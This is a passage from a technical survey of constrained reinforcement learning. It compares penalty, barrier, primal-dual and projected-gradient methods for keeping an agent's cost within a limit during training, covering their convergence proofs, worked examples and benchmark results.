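If the two-state agent learns both probabilities under the same limit of 0.25, its optimal multiplier is again 1, and a small change in σ around that value determines whether the penalised optimum is safe. With σ = 1.1, the optimum is the safe policy (1, 0.25). With σ = 0.9, it is (1, 1), whose cost of 1 is four times the limit. At σ = 1, every policy with p = 1 and q ≥ 0.25 is optimal, including those that exceed the limit, so the weight must be strictly larger than the multiplier, not just "at least"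 as large, as the theorem states.

The proof of exactness is short, and it shows what convexity contributes. Let ν* be the optimal multiplier and take σ > ν*. For any policy over the limit,

Ĵ(π) − σ (Ĵ_C(π) − d)  <  Ĵ(π) − ν* (Ĵ_C(π) − d)  ≤  the best reward under the constraint.

The strict inequality requires only that the policy is over the limit. The second inequality needs strong duality, which follows from convexity in the action probabilities for the surrogate problem and from the zero duality gap result for the whole CMDP. Neither result automatically holds when optimising over a network's weights.

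For example, suppose a network can represent only policies whose reward is the square of their cost c, with c between 0 and 1. Under a limit of 0.25, the best choice is c = 0.25, where the multiplier is 0.5. A weight of σ = 0.6 exceeds this multiplier, but the penalised objective is higher at c = 1 (0.55) than at c = 0.25 (0.0625). A gradient method that starts below the limit and takes small steps would stop at 0.25, since that is a local maximum. One that starts above 0.3 would climb to 1. Only a weight above 1.25 makes c = 0.25 the global optimum.

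A very large weight magnifies errors in the predicted cost. P3O predicts cost from data collected with the old policy, so its prediction has an error that grows with √δ, as in CPO. The penalty multiplies this error by the weight σ, so Zhang and colleagues bound the worst-case error in the objective by a multiple of σm√δ for m constraints. Large weights also make gradient steps overshoot. In the example with p = 1 and a step size of 0.1, a weight of 2 makes the agent alternate between q = 0.2 and q = 0.3. A weight of 20 sends it from 0.3 to zero in one step, and it loses reward while it climbs back.

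The weight σ therefore has to exceed an unknown multiplier, but not by much. Zhang and colleagues describe a schedule that raises σ during each update, up to a maximum. They report that a fixed σ also works across tasks if the advantages are first rescaled to roughly a standard normal distribution.

The code changes the problem once more by building on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used first-order method that limits how much the objective can gain from changing an action's probability. For each sample, PPO compares the ratio of new to old probability with a version clipped to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. P3O uses the smaller of the two resulting values for reward and the larger for cost. The clipped estimate of cost is therefore never below the unclipped one, which makes it conservative.

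Clipping can also slow a recovery. Suppose that p = 1 and q = 0.4, so the agent is well over the limit of 0.25. As q falls, samples of the risky action stop contributing to the penalty's gradient at q = 0.32, when that action's probability has dropped by 20%. Samples of the safe action stop contributing at q = 0.28, when its probability has risen by 20%. The penalty is still positive at q = 0.28, but its gradient is zero, so no value of σ can lower q further until the agent collects new data.

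Zhang and colleagues claim that their ideal update gives hard constraint satisfaction and steady improvement. But that update uses states from the new policy, so its predictions are exact and a single update amounts to solving the entire CMDP. Any method that could do this would have the same guarantee. For the clipped loss that P3O actually minimises, they prove neither a limit on each policy's cost nor convergence to a safe final policy.

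### Switching between reward and cost

Another way to avoid the lag is to stop pursuing reward whenever the cost is too high. In *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021), the agent estimates the cost of its current policy. If the estimate is at most d + τ, where τ is a small tolerance (η in the paper), the agent takes one step to increase reward. Otherwise it takes one step to reduce a cost that exceeds this threshold. The method has no multiplier to tune, and training may start from an unsafe policy.

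Xu and colleagues prove that this rule approaches the global optimum even though the problem is non-convex in the weights. For a softmax policy stored as a table, with natural policy gradient steps, both the loss of reward and the constraint violation after T updates are at most of order

√(|S||A|) / ( (1−γ)^1.5 √T ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The result holds with high probability and allows for errors in estimating the policy's value. The tolerance τ must shrink at the same rate. With two states, two actions and γ = 0.99, the bound falls to 1 after about four million updates if we take the hidden constant to be 1. Each update also requires its own policy evaluation, whose length grows roughly in proportion to T.

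They prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer of m units, where only the incoming weights are trained. The rate in T is again 1/√T, with an additional error of order m^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors. Halving that additional error requires a network 256 times as wide. The primal-dual analysis they cite for function approximation gives the same rate for reward but a slower rate, T^(−1/4), for constraint violations.

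These bounds apply to the policy that the algorithm returns, which it picks at random from those that passed the cost test. The bound on lost reward is therefore an average over the accepted policies, and some may be much worse than others. Averaging matters less for cost, because every accepted policy passed the test and its true cost can exceed d + τ only through estimation error.

The theorem doesn't cover the policies that failed the test, which the agent also ran. For example, with τ = 0.02 and steps of 0.1, the earlier agent with p = 1 starts at q = 0.2, passes the test, moves to 0.3, fails, and moves back to 0.2. Half of the policies it runs break the limit, even though every policy it accepts is safe. To cover every policy the agent runs, the theorem would also need a bound on how much one reward step can raise the cost.

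The guarantee applies to an algorithm that one can run, at least for small problems. P3O has no such guarantee. Xu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover their experiments, which used TRPO steps and networks with two hidden layers of 128 units.

### Approaching the limit gradually

CRPO and P3O both let the agent head for the limit at full speed. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, instead reshape the trust region so that the agent slows down as it gets closer. Their method, C-TRPO, measures the distance between policies by the KL divergence plus a barrier term. If an update would use up a fraction x of the current slack, the barrier term is

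D_B = −x − log(1 − x).

D_B is zero when the cost doesn't change and infinite when the update would use all the slack. The trust region, D + βD_B ≤ δ, therefore excludes every policy that reaches the limit. With β = 1 and δ = 0.01, an update can use at most 13.5% of the slack. After ten updates that each use this maximum, about 23% of the original slack remains, so the agent can approach a solution on the boundary without crossing the boundary.

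In its ideal form, C-TRPO guarantees that if training starts from a safe policy, every later policy is safe. *Embedding Safety into RL* also claims that the continuous-time version converges to the best safe policy. An ordinary barrier with a fixed weight would stop the agent short of that policy, but C-TRPO's barrier moves back as the agent approaches.

C-TRPO's code is less strict because it predicts the cost from the old policy's states, estimates the slack from samples, and uses a quadratic expansion like TRPO's, which is a convex approximation. Errors from these steps can push the policy over the limit, where the barrier is undefined. C-TRPO then takes recovery steps similar to CPO's.

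Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, replace this update with a first-order one, called C3PO. It uses P3O's penalty but moves the point where the penalty begins. If the current policy has slack, the penalty starts once the predicted cost has used a fraction w of it:

maximise  Ĵ(π) − σ · max( 0, Ĵ_C(π) − J_C(π_k) − w (d − J_C(π_k)) ).

If the policy is already over the limit, the penalty is the same as P3O's. Setting w = 1 gives P3O throughout. In the experiments w is 0.05, so an agent with a cost of 0.20 and a limit of 0.25 can plan for a cost of at most 0.2025 at the next update. If its cost rises by the full allowance at every update, the gap between its cost and the limit halves in about 14 updates.

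For updates that raise the cost, this is equivalent to the barrier's constraint because D_B increases with x. A fraction of 0.05 corresponds to D_B ≤ 0.0013. Milosevic and colleagues then apply the exactness argument for penalties. Their proof assumes that the surrogate problem is convex in the policy, which holds when the policy is expressed as action probabilities. The theory therefore relies on convexity, although the code never solves a convex problem.

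The reserve absorbs prediction errors while the agent is far from the limit. At a cost of 0.20, the next policy's true cost could exceed the prediction by 0.0475 without breaking the limit. At a cost of 0.249, the reserve is less than 0.001. Errors caused by the change of policy also shrink as the steps get smaller, but sampling noise does not, so the reserve gives less protection near the limit, where the agent ends up.

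Milosevic and colleagues aim mainly for a safe final policy. They state that C3PO permits unsafe policies during training, and they list theoretical guarantees as future work. They prove that the ideal penalised update matches the ideal constrained one, but they show only by experiment that C3PO stays within the limit for most of training.

### Combining a penalty with a multiplier

A penalty's weight must be larger than the unknown multiplier, and a multiplier takes time to reach its correct value. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called FCPO. It starts with P3O's penalty and adds a variable ξ, which must equal the predicted slack d − Ĵ_C(π). The penalty becomes σ max(0, −ξ), so its kink is in the scalar ξ rather than in the policy.

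To solve this problem they use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits an optimisation problem into easier pieces. Write G(π) = Ĵ_C(π) − d for the predicted excess. The algorithm repeats three steps on each batch of data:

1. Improve the policy by maximising Ĵ(π) − (r/2)( G(π) + ξ + ν/r )² within the trust region, where r > 0 is a fixed weight.
2. Choose the ξ that minimises σ max(0, −ξ) + (r/2)( G + ξ + ν/r )².
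3. Update the multiplier: ν ← ν + r(G + ξ).

The second step has an exact solution. Substituting it into the third gives

ν ← min( σ, max( 0, ν + rG ) ).

This is the ordinary primal-dual rule with the penalty weight σ as a ceiling on the multiplier ν. FCPO is less sensitive to σ than P3O because σ has no effect on the multiplier until ν reaches it. Sun and colleagues found that their results changed little when they varied σ from 5 to 40.

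FCPO's multiplier also lags less than the plain one, since it responds to predicted cost and changes several times per batch. The squared term helps too, because it makes the total weight on the cost gradient in the policy step ν + r(G + ξ), which combines accumulated violations with the current prediction. Sun and colleagues interpret this as an implicit PID controller.

Their strongest theorem concerns an ideal version that adds worst-case error terms to reward and cost, much like the stricter update that Achiam and colleagues describe. They claim that, for a sufficiently large σ, each update keeps a safe policy safe while improving its reward, and never makes an unsafe policy more unsafe. However, it is unclear how large σ must be. If we know only that the penalised objective never gets worse, the violation could still grow by as much as the gain in reward divided by σ.

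Like Achiam and colleagues, Sun and colleagues replace the worst-case terms with a trust region to allow larger steps. Their bound on the next policy's cost is then CPO's bound plus any remaining predicted violation. This bound extends CPO's result to updates that start from an unsafe policy, but it is just as loose.

Neither result covers the code, which minimises a PPO-style clipped loss for a limited number of steps. The standard convergence theory for ADMM doesn't apply either, because the policy step is non-convex in the weights and the theory assumes a convex problem.

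### Scaling the correction to the slope of the cost

A fixed penalty weight ignores how quickly the cost responds to a change in the policy's weights. Where the cost is steep, a small step may be enough to restore safety and a large one overshoots, but the same large step may achieve very little where the cost is flat. *CSPO* addresses this by adding a correction that depends on the local slope of the cost to the primal-dual objective.

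Let g(θ) be the predicted excess over the limit. If we replace g by its tangent at θ_k, the shortest step back to the boundary is

x = − g(θ_k) ∇g(θ_k) / ‖∇g(θ_k)‖²,

which has length g/‖∇g‖. CSPO aims to remove only a fraction φ of the violation at a time (α in the paper), because a noisy gradient makes the full step risky. It therefore subtracts from the objective the term

q_k(θ) = (φ/2) · max(0, g(θ))² / ( ‖∇g(θ_k)‖² + a tiny constant ).

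At θ_k, following the gradient of this term with a step size of 1 gives exactly the shortened step. In the policy update, the correction acts as an addition to the multiplier:

effective multiplier = ν + φ · max(0, g(θ)) / ‖∇g(θ_k)‖².

The extra amount appears as soon as the predicted cost crosses the limit and disappears when the policy is safe again, while ν adjusts slowly. It responds to the current violation, like the proportional term in PID control, but its strength depends on the slope.

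CSPO keeps the constraint g(θ) ≤ 0 alongside the correction. The correction and its gradient are both zero at any feasible point, so the corrected problem has the same KKT points as the original, with the same multipliers. Any smooth penalty that vanishes on the feasible set would have this property, so it doesn't depend on dividing by the squared gradient norm.

The correction does not always reduce a violation, because the reward gradient may push harder in the other direction. Let G_R and G_g be upper bounds on the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. *CSPO* proves that a sufficiently small gradient step reduces the violation if

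g(θ) > G_R G_g / ( φ ‖∇g(θ)‖² / ‖∇g(θ_k)‖² ),

ignoring the tiny constant. Near θ_k the two norms almost cancel, so the threshold is about G_R G_g/φ. Below it, the theorem guarantees no decrease.

The agent with p = 1 and q = 0.4 exceeds its limit by 0.15. If it adjusts the logit of q, both gradients are 0.24. With φ = 0.3, the paper's setting for navigation tasks, the threshold is 0.0576/0.3 ≈ 0.19, so the violation is too small for the guarantee to apply. If ν = 0, the effective multiplier is about 0.78, below the required value of 1, so the cost keeps rising. With φ = 0.85, the setting for locomotion tasks, the threshold is about 0.07 and the effective multiplier is about 2.2, so the cost falls.

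Since φ cannot exceed 1, the threshold is always at least G_R G_g. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise the threshold tenfold. A multiplier that has already grown helps, but the theorem assumes the worst case of ν = 0, and ν may be 0 when the agent first violates the constraint.

The convergence theorem covers an idealised version that takes one policy step and one multiplier step at a time. This version comes within ε of satisfying the KKT conditions in about 1/ε⁶ steps if the functions are smooth, the gradients are bounded and the multiplier has a maximum. The policy's step size must be of order ε⁴, far smaller than the multiplier's. The code reverses this imbalance by taking many policy steps on each batch before updating the multiplier once. The theorem also relies on a result for one fixed objective, whereas CSPO recomputes the gradient norm for every batch.

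CSPO's theory thus covers where the ideal algorithm ends up and how it recovers from violations above the threshold. It doesn't bound the cost of each policy during training. In the code, the correction also depends on a noisy estimate of the cost gradient, so the implementation smooths and clips the scaling factor. According to *CSPO*, this estimate is least reliable when costs are sparse or discontinuous.

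## Can a gradient method keep every policy within the limit without convexity?

Multipliers and penalties push the cost down, but they don't bound how much one gradient step can raise it. If the cost return J_C is L-smooth in the weights, the smoothness inequality provides that bound, and the agent can use L, its slack and the cost gradient to calculate how far it can safely move.

### A step that stays within the limit

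Let s = d − J_C(θ) be the slack of the current policy, and suppose the agent changes its weights by a step x of length r. By the smoothness inequality,

J_C(θ + x) ≤ J_C(θ) + ∇J_C·x + (L/2)r².

The middle term is largest when the step points straight up the cost gradient, where it equals ‖∇J_C‖r. The new policy is therefore feasible, whatever the direction of the step, if

‖∇J_C‖r + (L/2)r² ≤ s.

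The largest r that satisfies this condition is

r = ( √(‖∇J_C‖² + 2Ls) − ‖∇J_C‖ ) / L.

For example, if s = 1, ‖∇J_C‖ = 2 and L = 4, the condition is 2r + 2r² ≤ 1, which holds for r up to about 0.37. The argument doesn't require J_C to be convex. If training starts from a feasible policy and every update obeys this rule, every later policy is feasible too.

Close to the limit, r is about s/‖∇J_C‖, so the permitted step shrinks in proportion to the slack. But r is the worst case over all directions. An agent that takes the direction into account can move 0.71 at right angles to the gradient and 1.37 directly against it. The steps that satisfy the inequality fill a ball of radius 0.87, centred 0.5 from the current weights in the direction of lower cost. This ball is a convex region inside the feasible set, which may itself be non-convex. On the boundary, where s = 0, the ball still has a radius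 of ‖∇J_C‖/L, so the agent can still move.

For the two-state agent at (p, q) = (0.5, 0.4), the cost pq has L = 1 and the slack is 0.05. If the agent raises both probabilities equally, the inequality allows an increase of up to 0.0525 in each, which brings the cost to exactly the limit of 0.25. The bound is tight here because the curvature of pq in this direction equals L.

The guarantee fails if the agent's value of L is too low. In the example with s = 1, an agent that assumed L = 2 would allow a step of 0.41. If the true constant is 4, the cost could then rise by 1.17 and break the limit.

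### Convex upper bounds and Taylor approximations

The right-hand side of the smoothness inequality is a convex quadratic function of x, and the linear cost model in CPO is also convex. Both lead to a convex problem at each update, but only the quadratic is an upper bound on the true cost. If a policy keeps this upper bound within the limit, its true cost is within the limit too. CPO's linear model is a Taylor approximation that can underestimate the cost, so a policy that keeps it within the limit may still violate the original constraint.

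Suppose the two-state agent always takes the first risk and learns only the logit of q, so its cost is q. Its current q is 0.2, and the cost limit is 0.25. The slope of the cost in the logit is 0.16, and L is about 0.096. Under the linear model, the logit can rise by 0.3125, which gives a cost of 0.2547, above the limit. Under the quadratic model, it can rise by 0.2876, which gives a cost just below the limit.

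The same error occurs with a convex cost. If the cost is θ₁² + θ₂² and the limit is 1, an agent at (1, 0) can move to (1, 0.1) without changing the linearised cost, but the true cost there is 1.01. Under the quadratic model with L = 2, the step exceeds the limit.

*FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How) applies a linear constraint of this type to each update of the weights. The permitted rate of increase in cost falls to zero as the policy reaches the limit. In continuous time, this keeps a feasible policy feasible. The proof doesn't cover finite steps, for which the method relies on a sufficiently small learning rate. The quadratic term replaces this requirement with a condition that the agent can check if it knows L.

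An upper bound on the cost can ensure safety without being convex. For example, the stricter update that Achiam and colleagues describe uses an upper bound on the true cost that is non-convex in θ. Convexity makes the bound easy to optimise over, but it doesn't ensure safety by itself, since the models of Yu and colleagues are convex and may still underestimate the cost.

### Log barriers with a controlled step

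A log barrier is an older way to keep an optimiser inside a feasible set. The agent maximises

J(θ) + ω log( d − J_C(θ) ),

where ω > 0 is a fixed weight. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the slack approaches zero. The gradient of this objective is

∇J(θ) − (ω/s) ∇J_C(θ),

so the barrier acts like a multiplier ν = ω/s that grows before the agent reaches the limit. Unlike the barrier in C-TRPO, it doesn't move with the policy, so the agent stops short of the limit. In the example with cost q and reward return 1 + q, the two gradients balance at s = ω. With ω = 0.01, the agent settles at q = 0.24 and loses 0.01 of reward.

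The barrier alone doesn't keep the agent safe, because a gradient step can jump over it. Suppose the agent adjusts q directly from 0.2 with a step size of 0.1. The effective multiplier is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so q rises by 0.08 to 0.28, which is over the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. If the agent kept using the gradient formula, the negative slack would make the multiplier negative, and the next step would take q to about 0.41.

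LB-SGD, a method that Usmanova and colleagues introduced in 2022 for general constrained problems, prevents this by shortening the step as the slack shrinks. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, adapt it to CMDPs. Their agent runs only its current policy, from the usual starting states, and doesn't need a simulator that can start in any state. It estimates the costs and gradients from these trajectories and limits the length of its step to

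s / ( √(Ls) + 2a ),

where s is now a lower confidence bound on the slack and a is an upper confidence bound on the slope of the cost along the step. By the smoothness inequality, a step of this length uses at most half the slack. A further cap on the step size accounts for the barrier's own curvature, which grows near the limit. In the example above, both rules allow q to rise by 0.025, so the cost goes to 0.225 instead of 0.28.

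The safety proof rests on the following assumptions:

- The gradient and the second derivatives of log π(a|s) with respect to the weights are bounded, which gives a value for L.
- Training starts from a known policy with positive slack in every constraint.
- Near the boundary, some direction increases the slack of every nearby constraint at a minimum rate. Without this condition, the policy can come exponentially close to the limit as ω shrinks, and the agent would need extremely accurate estimates there.

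Under these assumptions, all policies across T updates satisfy all m constraints with probability at least 1 − mTδ, where δ is a failure probability that the designer chooses. The required batch size grows only with log(1/δ), so it increases slowly as the designer demands higher confidence. For one constraint and 10,000 updates, a 95% guarantee requires δ = 0.000005. The logarithm is then about 12, compared with 3 for δ = 0.05.

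High accuracy requires many samples. The final slack is of order ω, so the barrier gradient magnifies an error in the estimated slack by about 1/ω. The gradient must be accurate to order ω, because the algorithm stops when the gradient's length falls below ω/2. The slack estimate must therefore be accurate to order ω², which takes about ω⁻⁴ trajectories per update. Convergence takes about ω⁻² updates. Since the loss of reward is proportional to ω, reaching an accuracy of ε takes about ε⁻⁶ samples in total, up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε multiplies the number of samples by about 64.

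Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with the sample complexity of ε⁻⁴ for C-NPG-PDA, a primal-dual method that guarantees zero violation only on average. They attribute the difference to safe exploration, but leave open whether safety requires so many samples or whether the number is due to their algorithm and analysis.

The last policy is nearly a global optimum, although the problem is non-convex in the weights. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the general analysis of LB-SGD would give only an approximate stationary point, after about ε⁻⁷ samples. The stronger result needs two further assumptions, neither of which the safety proof uses:

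- The Fisher matrix has a smallest eigenvalue that stays above some positive constant for every feasible policy.
- The policy class is rich enough to represent the advantages well. Any shortfall adds a permanent error to the final reward.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax networks fail the Fisher condition as they approach a deterministic policy. ReLU networks fail it everywhere because of their rescaling symmetry. For tabular softmax policies, Ni and Kamgarpour replace the condition with a weaker one, which also requires every state to be a possible starting state.

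Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO; Liu, Ding and Liu, 2020) also adds a log barrier to the reward but uses a fixed step size. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) write that IPO guarantees constraint satisfaction during training if the first policy is feasible, but Ni and Kamgarpour write that this requires tuning the step size by hand. The jump from 0.20 to 0.28 supports Ni and Kamgarpour, since a feasible start and a barrier did not prevent the violation. In their gridworld test, LB-SGD stayed safe without such tuning and reached the optimal policy, but it needed more samples per update near the limit.

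### Projecting the gradient step onto a ball

Mestres and colleagues use the quadratic upper bound directly. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, estimates the reward gradient g, the cost gradient b and the slack s of the current policy. It then solves

maximise gᵀx − ‖x‖²/(2h)  subject to  bᵀx + ‖x‖²/(2h) ≤ ws.

Here h is a step size and w, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the slack that one update may use. (Mestres and colleagues write αh for w.) The objective and the constraint are both convex in x. With exact estimates, substituting the constraint into the smoothness inequality gives

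new slack ≥ (1 − w)s + ½(1/h − L)‖x‖².

If h is at most 1/L, both terms are non-negative for a feasible policy, so the next policy is feasible too. If the policy is over the limit, s is negative, and the violation shrinks by at least the fraction w at each update, provided the problem has a solution.

The solution has a simple geometric form. The plain gradient step would be hg. The constraint allows a ball of steps centred at −hb with radius h√(‖b‖² + 2ws/h), and the algorithm moves to the point in this ball nearest to hg. In terms of a multiplier, the formula that Mestres and colleagues give simplifies to

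ν = max( 0, ‖g + b‖ / √(‖b‖² + 2ws/h) − 1 )  and  x = h(g − νb)/(1 + ν).

This is a primal-dual step whose multiplier and step size are recomputed from the current slack. It needs no Fisher matrix, conjugate gradients or iterative solver. An agent with one constraint can therefore solve a convex problem at each update with little more computation than two gradients require.

For the agent at q = 0.2, the reward and cost gradients in the logit are both 0.16. With h = 10 and w = 0.5, this gives ν ≈ 0.83 and a step of 0.149, which raises the cost to 0.225. The next three updates raise it to about 0.237, 0.244 and 0.247, roughly halving the slack each time. A plain primal-dual method whose multiplier starts at zero would take the full gradient step of 1.6 and raise the cost to about 0.55.

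RL-SGF is a special case of the moving balls algorithm, which Auslender, Shefi and Teboulle published in 2010. It is also a discrete version of the safe gradient flow, a continuous-time process by Allibhoy and Cortés that never leaves the feasible set. Both come from outside reinforcement learning. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) introduces RSGF-RL, which extends RL-SGF to several constraints and lets the agent reuse episodes from earlier policies. With more than one constraint, the update is still a convex problem, but it generally needs a numerical solver.

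### How many episodes the guarantee needs

The agent has only estimates of g, b and s, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic. Suppose the estimate of the cost is wrong by at most e, and so is the estimate of its gradient. For a step of length r, these errors can add at most e(1 + r) to the predicted cost. The next policy is therefore safe if e is at most

M = ( (1 − w)s + ½(1/h − L)r² ) / (1 + r).

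M is the reserve that the update leaves for estimation error. Mestres and colleagues prove that the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ if the number of episodes N exceeds both

2σ² log(1/δ) / M²  and  2nσ_g² log(n/δ) / M²,

where n is the number of weights, and σ and σ_g bound the cost of an episode and each coordinate of its gradient estimate. The agent can compute M only after collecting data. It therefore runs a batch, checks the conditions, and runs more episodes if they fail.

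Both conditions scale with 1/M². If each update halves the slack and the step is short, the required number of episodes roughly quadruples with each update. This number grows without limit as the policies approach a solution on the boundary. With q constraints and H updates, all the policies are safe with probability at least 1 − 2qHδ.

RSGF-RL converges to the set of KKT points with probability one if its step sizes shrink suitably, its estimates become exact in the limit, and every subproblem has a solution. This guarantee is weaker than LB-SGD's near-global result, but it doesn't need the Fisher condition.

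Reusing old episodes is also difficult because the agent has to reweight each one by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies, which is a product over all its steps. In the general bound, this can multiply the possible error by (1/ν₀)^(T+1), where ν₀ is the smallest action probability and an episode has T + 1 steps. For ν₀ = 0.5 and 51 steps, the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁵. Mestres and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for old policies that are close to the current one.

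### What the experiments test

Mestres and colleagues tested RL-SGF on a robot that moves in two dimensions towards a target while avoiding five obstacles. One version of the robot can move in any direction, and the other has to steer. They compared RL-SGF with CPO and with a primal-dual method whose multiplier started at 0 or 4, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Free-moving: return | Free-moving: safe policies | Steering: return | Steering: safe policies |
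|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

RL-SGF and CPO differ little in safety, but both differ greatly from the primal-dual method. Over the 1,500 training updates for the free-moving robot, RL-SGF produced an average of 0.6 unsafe policies per run and CPO produced 1.8. Mestres and colleagues also used a restricted form of CPO, with the identity matrix in place of its Fisher matrix, so RL-SGF's higher return may not hold against standard CPO.

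These runs fall far short of the theorem's conditions. In the free-moving task, each step inside the safe region contributes between −0.01 and 0 to the cost, and the limit is zero. With a discount factor of 0.98 and 51 steps, the slack can't exceed about 0.32. The settings correspond to w = 0.5, so for a short step the reserve M is at most about 0.16. The condition on the cost estimate alone would then require about 240,000 episodes per update for a 90% guarantee, whereas the experiment used 100.

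Mestres and colleagues suspect that their bound is conservative, and their results support this. With only 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of the policies were unsafe, and with 400 there were no violations. But these percentages come from one task, and the theorem does not explain them.

The step size raises the same problem. In the navigation task for RSGF-RL, the formula that Mestres and colleagues give for L yields at least 2,000, so the theorem would require a step size h below 0.0005, but they used 0.1. The true value of L may be far smaller than the formula gives, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

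RSGF-RL outperformed CPO on this task and on a second one, where a cart must balance a pole without hitting a wall. All the methods stayed safe on the second task. The best version of RSGF-RL clipped the reweighting factors for old data to between 0.8 and 1.2, which reduces noise but biases the estimates. The theorem assumes unbiased estimates, so it doesn't cover this version.

A feasible starting policy can also be hard to find. For the free-moving robot, Mestres and colleagues used the obstacles' positions to hand-design an initial policy that pushed the robot away from them. For the steering robot, they found it difficult to construct any safe policy other than standing still, so they started from random parameters. Those runs therefore tested whether the method could recover from an unsafe policy rather than whether it stayed safe from the first update.

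### When the constraint is known exactly

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) applies the same update to a problem without sampling error in the constraints. A control barrier function measures how safe a system's current state is. A filter based on it changes each action as little as necessary to keep the state in a safe region. The filter can leave the system stuck at an undesired resting point, so Chen and colleagues train both the underlying controller and the filter to reduce this problem.

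The filter constrains the state at every moment, while the gradient method constrains the parameters at every update to ensure that the underlying controller would remain stable without the filter. For the linear systems in the paper, the parameter constraints are explicit formulas, so the agent can calculate their values and gradients exactly.

The agent still estimates the gradient of its objective from simulated trajectories. But if the first controller satisfies the constraints and the step size is small enough, every later controller satisfies them with certainty, however wrong the gradient estimate is. A bad estimate only slows or misdirects learning. By the same reasoning, an agent in a CMDP should use its data to estimate the cost first, because errors in the reward gradient can't make a policy unsafe.

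To be certain that every policy stays within the limit, Chen and colleagues also need to know the system's equations and the shape of the safe region in advance. Their tests use linear controllers for a point moving in a plane.

### From small policies to large networks

The policies in these experiments are simpler than a typical deep network, though not always smaller. The steering robot's policy has 8,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 4,500 weights in the network Achiam and colleagues used for their four-legged robot. But it computes its average action as a weighted sum of fixed, bell-shaped functions of the robot's position, and each parameter affects only one term. In a deep network, the layers multiply one another's weights, so the curvature can grow with the weights and there may be no single L that holds everywhere. Mestres and colleagues keep the parameters inside a ball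 of fixed radius, which would also help to bound L for a smooth network, but a ReLU network would still not be smooth.

Even where L exists, worst-case formulas for L give very short steps. Ni and Kamgarpour use L = (M_g² + M_h)/(1−γ)², where M_g and M_h bound the first and second derivatives of log π. If both are 1 and γ = 0.99, L is 20,000. With a slack of 5, their rule limits the step length to 0.016, even in a direction that leaves the cost unchanged to first order. An agent can't safely find a smaller value of L by trying longer steps, because a step that turns out to be too long has already produced an unsafe policy.

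The dependence on the number of weights, n, may be less of an obstacle. The episode bound for RL-SGF grows slightly faster than n, so a network with a million weights would need more than 100 times as many episodes as the steering robot's policy. The bound grows this way partly because it treats each coordinate of the gradient separately. Ni and Kamgarpour bound the length of the whole gradient, and n doesn't appear explicitly in their result, although M_g may be larger for a bigger network.

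Ni and Kamgarpour report that IPO and the original LB-SGD both succeeded on benchmark control problems, so log barriers can work beyond gridworlds. To extend the guarantee to a large network, researchers must also establish a valid L along the whole training path and collect batches large enough for the confidence bounds. The experiments with RL-SGF and RSGF-RL do neither, even for their simpler policies.

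## Which methods violate the limit less in experiments, and what do they cost to run?

Nobody has verified that the conditions behind the strongest guarantees hold for the deep networks practitioners usually train, so the choice between methods depends largely on experiments. Researchers have compared CPO with other methods since 2017, and their results conflict, sometimes for the same algorithm on the same task.

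### CPO against a running multiplier

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, a simulated robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower safe region. In Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs. They trained a point mass and a four-legged "ant" robot on both tasks, and a humanoid only on Circle. They repeated the training with five random seeds for the point mass and ten for the other robots.

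CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five experiments. The primal-dual baseline usually ended within the limit but didn't stay there throughout training. On the Circle task, it roughly satisfied the constraint until the ant learned to run, at around update 350. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward. A fixed penalty was no easier to set, since the ant incurred very high costs with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

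Both methods in this experiment used convex approximations, so it doesn't test whether they are needed. Achiam and colleagues made the baseline's trust region updates equivalent to CPO's to keep the comparison fair. The main difference was that CPO recomputed the multiplier at every update, while the baseline carried it over from the previous one.

The ranking changed in 2019, when Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of harder navigation tasks. They compared CPO with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which add a Lagrange multiplier to PPO and TRPO and update it during training. Both Lagrangian methods enforced the limit more reliably than CPO. *CSPO* cites this benchmark as evidence that simpler first-order methods can match or beat second-order ones. That may be true of PPO-Lagrangian, but TRPO-Lagrangian linearises its objective and uses the Fisher matrix, as CPO does,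 so its better record can't come from avoiding convex approximations.

### FOCOPS earns more reward, but CPO stays within the limit

The FOCOPS paper compares four methods on six simulated robots with a speed limit. The cost at each step is the robot's speed, and the limit is half the cost an unconstrained PPO agent incurs after a million training steps. Zhang and colleagues ran ten seeds and averaged the last 100 episodes.

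| Robot | Limit | CPO: cost | FOCOPS: cost | CPO: return | FOCOPS: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 100.25 | 102.75 | 1,406 | 1,830 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 150.05 | 152.36 | 1,471 | 1,612 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 80.39 | 81.84 | 1,167 | 1,953 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 15.83 | 18.63 | 3,953 | 4,530 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 23.88 | 25.29 | 20.3 | 31.9 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 78.12 | 81.27 | 1,040 | 2,486 |

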